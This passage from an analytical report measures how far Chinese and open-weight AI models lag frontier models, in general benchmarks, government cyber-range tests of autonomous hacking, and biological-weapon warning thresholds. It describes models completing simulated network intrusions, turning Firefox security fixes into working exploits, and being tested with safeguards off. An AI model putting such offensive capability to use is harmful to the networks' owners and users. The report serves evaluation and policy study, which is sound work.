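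That estimate used data up to about December 2025, but Epoch's scores from 1 September 2026 cover models released up to 13 August. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed that level on 11 December 2025, so China was seven months behind. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The first American model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March 2026, so the lag fell to 133 days, or a little over four months. No better Chinese model appeared in the next four weeks, so by 13 August the lag had grown to more than five months.

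The lag always grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. Accurate measurements on 15 July and 16 July would have given very different lags, so an average over many months is more informative than a figure for any one day.

More recent estimates differ widely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model on 3 December 2026, using a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. A week earlier, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) had said that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, takes its four-month figure from a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Ahmed's figure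 describes a possible future gap, so it doesn't contradict a current lag of three or four months. The three estimates also differ in their dates and in what they compare.

Percentages are harder to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting this score gap into a time lag requires knowing how quickly the leader gained its last 3 percent. On the ECI, a percentage gap would have no fixed meaning, because it depends on the values Epoch chose for the scale's two anchors. In mid-August the best American model had 162.5 points and the best Chinese model 157.3, a difference of 3 percent. If Epoch had set the anchors at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same models would have scored 62.5 and 57.3, a difference of 8 percent.

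A national lag also compares only the best company in each country. In August 2026, xAI released Grok 4.6, which scored 156.2, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 155.2. Both models scored below Kimi K3 and were about six months behind the American frontier. Evidently, an American company with access to American chips can still fall behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Open-weight and closed models

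In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about three months, or 7 points, behind the best models on average. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the change as a slight widening of the gap.

The evidence that the gap widened is weak. The more exact October figure was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so four months is well within the earlier margin of error. The two studies also averaged differently. The October study averaged the time open-weight models took to reach each level of ability, while the May study averaged the lag over days, so its figure includes the time when the lag was growing between releases.

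The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A study that counted only the day of release would report 64 days, and one that averaged over the whole period would report more.

The gap between open and closed models has also varied widely around its average. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that Epoch rated on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. The gap reopened that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

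Epoch's average gap was seven months for Chinese models but only about three for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Llama helps explain the difference. It was American and open-weight, so it narrowed the gap between open and closed models without narrowing the gap between China and the United States. Epoch also used a stricter rule for Chinese models, which had to come within 1 point of the American score, whereas an open-weight model only had to be statistically indistinguishable from the closed one.

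By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Amazon released Ergo, the best American one, on 1 December. Raschka found that it was 175 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 64 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. Raschka's scores also imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anyone could therefore download a model with a better general score than Anthropic's best public model of five months earlier. Its hacking ability may have been further behind, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in that area.

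#### Why 8 points came out as four months

Epoch's May figures seem to contradict each other. The best score rises by 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap should mean a lag of about seven months, but Epoch measured four months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counted as catching up. ECI scores have a margin of error, so Epoch repeated its calculation many times, each time with a random resample of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beat an earlier leader in at least 5 percent of these runs, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up. An open-weight model could therefore count as matching a leader even if its best-estimate score was several points lower.

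When Epoch applied a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to score higher than the leader, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 8-point score gap does not include the looser rule's allowance either, because it is the best estimate of the leader's score minus the best estimate of the follower's. The fair comparison is therefore between seven months and six.

The conversion's assumption that the frontier rises smoothly can explain the remaining month of difference, because the frontier actually moves in jumps as companies release new models. The 8-point gap is also uncertain. Its 90 percent confidence interval is 7 to 11 points, which at 14 points a year means a lag of 6.0 to 9.4 months.

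The generous rule can make a follower appear closer to the leader when researchers know less about it. A new model with few benchmark results has a wide margin of error, so it can more easily beat an earlier leader in 5 percent of the runs. Four months is a reasonable estimate of when an open-weight model might have caught up, but six months is a better estimate of when it probably had.

### How long rivals took to match each record

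The table shows how many months passed before another developer first matched each of six record-setting OpenAI models, which is a simple way to check whether lags are shrinking. A model counts as a match only if it scored at least as high, based on Epoch's scores from September 2026. Each lag runs between the two models' release dates, as listed by Epoch.

| OpenAI model | Release | ECI | First other company | Lag | First Chinese model | Lag |
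|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | 12 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek (R1) | 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 7 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 3 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
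| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | 4 | Kimi K3 | 7 |

OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 was unusually long. Anthropic took almost a year to match it, Google took 14 months, and the first open-weight model to match it, Llama 3.1-405B, came out after 16 months. The length of the gap again depends on what counts as a match. Epoch's October 2025 study counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. The first Chinese model to score at least as high as GPT-4 came out 18 months after it.

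DeepSeek's R1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in January 2025, 130 days after their release in September 2024 and before any American rival did. This is often described as DeepSeek matching OpenAI in four months, but OpenAI had released the full o1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 3 points below it. An updated R1 came within 1 point in May 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in July.

R1 was between one and four months behind OpenAI when it was released. It scored higher than a model from four months earlier and lower than one from five weeks earlier, and no OpenAI model in between had the same score. Raschka's figure for R1, on the other index, is also 130 days. Any lag measured between two releases has a similar uncertainty, because companies don't release a model at every level of ability.

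The seven months that another company took to match o3 is also uncertain. In July 2025, less than three months after o3, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of it, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. If Grok 4 counts as a match, the lag is three months, and the lags in the other-company column become 12, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4 months.

For Chinese models, the lag fell from 18 months to four months by January 2025, then rose and stayed between seven and nine. Rivals follow much more closely than they did in GPT-4's time, but the lag hasn't continued to shrink. Six models are too few to show whether the lag rises and falls in regular cycles. The shortest lag came just after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, when a follower could catch up a lot by adopting one new method.

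The leaders now improve more than twice as fast as they did in 2023, so it is harder for a follower to stay the same number of months behind. A follower seven months behind now trails by about 8 points, compared with 3.5 at the 2023 pace.

### The forecast that leaders would become uncatchable

In a document for investors, reported by the news site TechCrunch in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. Anthropic was trying to raise billions of dollars at the time, so it had good reason to tell investors that a lead would be permanent.

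The forecast is about what happens after 2026, so nobody can fully test it yet, but there is little sign of it coming true. OpenAI held the record at the end of 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Anthropic passed that model in four months and Moonshot in seven. Anthropic's record in November 2026 went unmatched for only about a week. The followers' lag dropped sharply in July 2026 with the release of Kimi K3, whereas it would grow by a month every month if the leaders were becoming uncatchable. Anthropic's view has also changed. By June 2026, it expected many other companies to match its Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

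A weaker version of the forecast fits the data better. The leading group may well be hard to join, even though none of its members has been able to pull away from the others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set every record on the index from March 2023 to November 2026. xAI fell further behind the frontier, from less than three months when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 to six months with Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

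The reasoning behind the forecast could still prove right. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might grow. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was about 6 points above the trend Epoch had fitted to earlier reasoning models, at the top of the range Epoch expected for that date. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to research may be accelerating progress, but point out that this is a single score. GPT-6.2 Astra tied that score a week later, which suggests that any acceleration wasn't confined to one company.

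### Which way the measurements err

Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, probably because open-weight developers work harder to raise their scores on the public tests. A company can do this by training on similar problems, or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. The model then improves more on the test than at anything else. Closed developers can do the same, so this shortens the measured lag only if followers do it more, as Epoch suspects.

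Companies also choose which results to publish. Epoch tries to correct for this by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores. Any remaining bias favours the most selective company, which could be the leader or the follower.

#### Saturated tests

A test that has become too easy usually understates the leader's advantage. If the leader and the follower both score 99 percent, the leader may still be far more capable, but researchers would need a harder test to measure the difference.

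Perfect scores can have the opposite effect in the ECI. Epoch's formula never predicts a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch changes perfect scores to 99.9 percent before fitting the index. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9 percent puts a model's capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 97 percent puts it 17 points above. The difference between 97 and 100 percent on an easy test would then look like 16 ECI points. If Epoch changed perfect scores to 99 percent instead, it would look like only 5.

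These figures are for a single test. The ECI combines many tests, and a model must have several scores in the middle of the range, so the effect on its final score should be much smaller. The effect is still a reason for caution about exact scores at the top of the scale. Tim H (2026) raised this objection in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

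#### Missing followers

At least one error makes followers look further behind than they are. Epoch can't score a model until enough people have tested it, and new open-weight models often have to wait for enough results. In October 2025, Epoch had too few results to score two recent ones, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and warned that the current gap therefore probably looked larger than it was. This error mostly affects the latest figure and shrinks as results come in.

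#### Release dates

All these lags run from one release to another, but a company can have a capability long before it releases it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The first Chinese model to match it, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026, nine months after o3's release but 13 months after its announcement.

If leaders hold finished models back for longer than followers do, the measured lag is shorter than the true one. There is some reason to expect this, since leaders can spend more time on safety testing, while followers have to release quickly to get noticed. But followers also hold models back, and if they did so for longer than leaders, the measured lag would be longer than the true one. Researchers could calculate the true lag from training dates, but companies rarely publish them.

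#### Stronger models inside companies

Developers never release some models, and release others only to a few customers. Epoch says its figures may understate the true gap because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka notes that companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders, is the clearest case of a model missing from these measurements. Epoch's September list has no score for it and shows OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the world's best model from 23 April to 9 June. A measurement made in May would have compared open-weight models with GPT-5.5 Pro and left out Mythos Preview.

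For misuse by outsiders, the lag between public releases is still the right one to measure. For loss of control, or secret use of a model to speed up research, the relevant lag is between the best models inside each company, which outsiders can't measure unless the companies let them test those models.

Apart from the missing followers, most of these errors probably make followers look closer than they are. For open-weight models, the strict figure of six months is therefore probably more accurate than the headline figure of four. The lag behind the best unreleased models is probably longer still, though nobody knows by how much. Correcting these errors would not raise the lag to the 12 to 18 months that rivals needed to match GPT-4, unless companies are hiding much stronger models than outsiders suspect.

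#### What the lag would be if the leaders slowed down

Another problem with using any of these lags to predict the effect of restraint is that they all come from a period when the leading American companies kept releasing stronger models. For that reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those China develops itself and those it gets from the United States, for example by training on the outputs of American models.

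Suppose a Chinese company is seven months behind and the American leaders stop improving. If the company makes all of its progress independently, it will catch up in seven months. If half of its speed comes from following American models, it will slow down as it runs out of new advances to follow, and might need more than a year. The measured lag is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell how much the company depends on American models.

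## Government and independent tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It gives models from different developers the same tasks, so its results are the most direct check available on whether rivals reach the same dangerous capability.

### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is the narrow task, which covers one skill, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 of these tasks. The easiest 18 suit someone like a data analyst, who has a technical background but knows little about security. The hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years' experience.

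A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model, starting with access to one part, has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each run stops after 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model can have every skill the attack requires and still fail because it loses track of its plan. AISI can see where a model got stuck, but not whether it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long task.

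AISI also measures progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for each narrow task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the length of task the best models complete 80 percent of the time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, a follower four months behind the leader could manage tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind could manage tasks about a third as long.

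The narrow tasks then became too easy for the leading models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with older ones. Most later evidence about the leading models therefore comes from cyber ranges.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

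In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and given it to selected defenders, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

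On AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. The 2.8-point difference is too small to rank the models, though the technology news site The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.5 had "edged out" Mythos Preview. At most 34 of the 96 tasks in AISI's full set are expert-level, because at least 62 are easier. With 34 tasks, a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about 8 points.

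The numbers of completed attacks are even less certain. A model that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For 3 of 10, the range is 7 to 65 percent.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of results. Two equally good models could differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had finished it.

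Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why people disagreed about how close Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Some early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave to defenders on 7 April. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the models. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, using a modified form of its method for measuring general ability. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The 90 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

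OpenAI therefore matched the first published result within weeks, but probably not the model that Anthropic's partners were using. Matching that model took a little longer. By late July, publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, though some of these models may have been Anthropic's own.

#### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch's review distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack. Reports about Mythos often combined the two. Nearly all the benchmarks in Epoch's index measure exploit development, the skill in which Mythos Preview had clearly improved.

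The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

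One of the hardest tests was curl, a program for transferring data whose code people and AI tools had already checked many times. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than earlier tools. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but the result suggests that followers were closer to Mythos in discovery than in exploit development. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves a lot of time for the people who check its reports.

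#### OpenAI takes the lead

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, runs a benchmark of long attacks called CyScenarioBench. Epoch's review lists scores of 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Epoch confirmed with Irregular that the results from different developers are comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports scores of 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore passed Anthropic's June model on this test within about three months.

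Irregular also found an improvement on FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty are a poor guide to how well models will do. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, called Elite.

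Some American companies fell behind. Epoch's June review gives a score of zero on CyScenarioBench for both Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### Open-weight models from July to October

In July AISI published its first comparison of open-weight models with the leading closed models. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On the narrow tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

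The range of 4 to 7 months applies only to the best open-weight model, and others were further behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

The open-weight models were much cheaper, though. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, but a comparison that gives every model the same number of tokens can understate how useful a cheap model is to an attacker.

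Two features of AISI's method could also distort the measured lag, in opposite directions. AISI did not tune the open-weight models or build special software around them, so it probably slightly underestimated what they could do. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can spend months improving a model for one purpose. AISI also found that the newest leading models gained the most from larger token limits and would probably have improved further beyond 100 million tokens, so a fixed limit hides some of their advantage.

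#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model "significantly below" the newest leading models. AISI and CAISI ran the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities.

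Their main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each of the 16 stages it reaches on the way to a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a score of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. That works out to about five stages on average for Kimi K3 and about twelve for the American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, full control of the target program, while the American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

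On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it finished the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before April.

We cannot infer from the 44-point score gap how many months behind Kimi K3 was, because the leaders had made an unusually large jump in April. A model that had not matched that jump by July would look far behind even if it was only four or five months late. UK AISI and CAISI could also run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

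#### GLM-5.3

Epoch's October estimate uses many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one of them. According to its summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the hacking index and matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

Even that far behind, GLM-5.3 could attack widely used software. Later in October, Epoch reported that the model had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. The published fixes gave the model a strong hint about where the flaws were, so this was much easier than finding them unaided. A closed model could have done the same thing half a year earlier, but that makes little difference to Firefox's users.

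### The harder ranges of December

By late 2026 AISI needed harder ranges. The Last Ones, an earlier range, has a weakly defended network and an attack path that its designers built in. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) designed a new range, Zero Energy, as a company network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as seeing whether a model could find an attack path that nobody had planted.

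On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. That is far better evidence than 3 out of 10, since a model with a success rate below about 74 percent would be very unlikely to succeed 12 times in a row. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of compute.

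The result still has weaknesses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup mistake gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the public could not expect the same help from the released model.

A week later AISI published a comparison between an open-weight model and Anthropic's best model of the summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges, all with better security than The Last Ones. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

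| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | finished 3 of 10 attempts | finished 2 of 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | finished once | came close but never finished |
| Zero Energy | never finished | never finished |

Kimi K3.1 Pro did slightly better, but with so few successes, either model could be the better one. "Comparable" is a fair description. Zero Energy adds little to the comparison, because two models can both fail the same test and still differ widely in ability.

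Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published its weights on 4 November. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so the lag was four and a half months, or nearly five counting to the date anyone could download the model. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July while openly available models had become more capable.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. For an attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI would block, the best available model may well be an open-weight one, even if it is several months behind. Such attackers gained a lot on 4 November, although the overall lag had hardly changed.

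None of these ranges had people defending them, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Real defenders would make every model less successful and could also change the ranking, because a slow, quiet model might do better on a guarded network than one that gets further on an unguarded one. The lags therefore apply to attacks on unmonitored networks, which many small organisations have. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

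### How long followers took

The table collects the lags from these tests. Unless it gives another date, each lag runs from the leader's release to the follower's.

| Leader | Follower | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | First completion of The Last Ones | 23 days, to AISI's report |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | CyScenarioBench | About 3 months at most |
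| Closed models of 2024 and 2025 | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Average progress on The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
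| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | First completion of The Last Ones | 100 days |
| Closed frontier | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new ranges | 4.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Zero Energy | Not matched by 8 December |

The two rows about first completions show short lags partly because a model needs to succeed only once, so a lucky run is enough. Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview by that standard after 100 days, but its average progress was still far below the leaders'. Averages are more reliable for comparing models, although one success may be all that matters to somebody who can try an attack hundreds of times.

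The last row has no lag yet. AISI had not tested the newest models from Anthropic and Google on Zero Energy when it published OpenAI's results, so it is unclear whether only OpenAI had reached that level. Martin reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 sometime in 2027. This forecast is cautious, because a lag of 4 to 7 months from December would end between April and July.

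#### Has China matched Mythos?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly predicted that China would match Mythos within twelve months, which means by April 2027 if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six and a half months after that announcement. It did about as well on AISI's ranges as Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. The prediction therefore came true more than five months early for attacks on whole networks.

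It is less clear whether the prediction has come true for exploit development, the skill in which Mythos Preview had improved most. Kimi K3 was very weak at it in July, and AISI's December comparison covers only network attacks. GLM-5.3's work on Firefox shows that a Chinese open-weight model can write working attacks on a modern browser when it has the fixes to work from.

In June, Anthropic published a forecast that many other developers would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI and Moonshot arguably had such models by early December, at the start of that period. The forecast can't yet be judged right or wrong, because two developers are not "many".

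### Is hacking skill a by-product?

According to The Decoder, AISI's explanation for why rivals reach similar hacking abilities so quickly is that these abilities increasingly come from general improvements in programming and in working independently, without any special training in attacks.

GPT-5.5 is good evidence for this. OpenAI could not have copied Mythos Preview in three weeks, so it must have reached a similar level independently. The speed of progress also fits, since AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's measurements of ordinary software work. However, two trends can rise together for different reasons, and all the leading companies had bigger models and more compute at the same time.

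The main evidence against the idea that hacking ability simply comes with general ability is that some followers do worse at hacking than their general scores would suggest. When Kimi K3 came out, it was a little over four months behind the American frontier on Epoch's general index. But it did not take full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leaders succeeded in about half. If that idea were true, a model so close to the frontier should have succeeded at least occasionally.

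The Decoder suggests that distillation could be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would pick up Claude's general skills but see few examples of hacking. The Decoder thinks the joint assessment supports this, because the American models showed their full ability only with the filters off. That shows the ability was hard to copy through the public service, but not that Moonshot had tried to copy it. A model that was several months behind would also have done badly, because the leaders had improved so much in April.

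Kimi K3.1 Pro makes a lasting barrier look less likely. It came out 100 days after Kimi K3 and matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges. If Moonshot depended on answers that Anthropic's filters withheld, it quickly found another source of the skill. But the two comparisons used different tests, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be weak at the exploits that Kimi K3 failed at.

The usual lag in hacking is close to the lag in general ability, which also weakens it as evidence against the by-product explanation. GLM-5.3's hacking lag is 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI found a general lag of four months, or six under its stricter rule for catching up. The six-month figure is the better comparison because the hacking estimate compares scores directly. Epoch also found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, a subject on which no company filters its answers.

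GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks but almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, a range that tests long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse on the range than on the tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had far fewer ranges than tasks. If the difference is real, it may have little to do with hacking, since a model that can't keep to a plan for 20 hours' worth of work would also fail at a long programming job. In that case, hacking ability would still be a by-product of general ability, but the general ability that matters most would be keeping to a plan, which short benchmarks measure poorly.

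A developer may still be able to deliberately weaken hacking ability that emerges as a by-product. Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how much difference this made without tests of the model from before the change. The released model could still complete attacks that Mythos 5 completed.

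## Danger thresholds and incidents reported by developers

Developers themselves provide most of the evidence on whether rivals' models have caught up at helping to build biological weapons and at speeding up a company's own research. A government can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, and it can't easily see how much a company's models speed up that company's research. Hacking ability is easier to test because a government can use a simulated network without harming anyone.

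### Biology warnings in 2025

The leading American AI companies have each published rules, called safety frameworks, on which capability levels require which safeguards. Between May and August 2025, three of the companies announced for the first time that a model had reached a warning level for biological or chemical weapons, or that they couldn't rule this out.

| Company | Model | Date | What the company announced |
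|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | It could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | It would treat the model as "High" capability, as a precaution |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | The model had reached an early-warning level |

Anthropic made its announcement first, OpenAI followed 56 days later, and Google followed 15 days after that, so all three came within 71 days. On Epoch's general index, another company usually took three or four months to match an OpenAI record.

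The three announcements mean different things. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon, but they had not shown that it could. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google sets its early-warning level below the level it considers dangerous. A cautious company with a weaker model could therefore have made its announcement before a less cautious company with a stronger one. The companies may also have influenced each other, since a warning is less embarrassing once a competitor has issued one.

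Anthropic's later documents show how uncertain such dates are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, defines the level in question, now called CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The company still found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed this threshold. In June, it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. On 1 September, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model did have them.

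More than 15 months passed between Anthropic's first precaution and that judgement. Its models could have crossed the threshold at almost any time in between, so a 71-day gap between companies is very weak evidence of which crossed it first.

#### A threshold that moved

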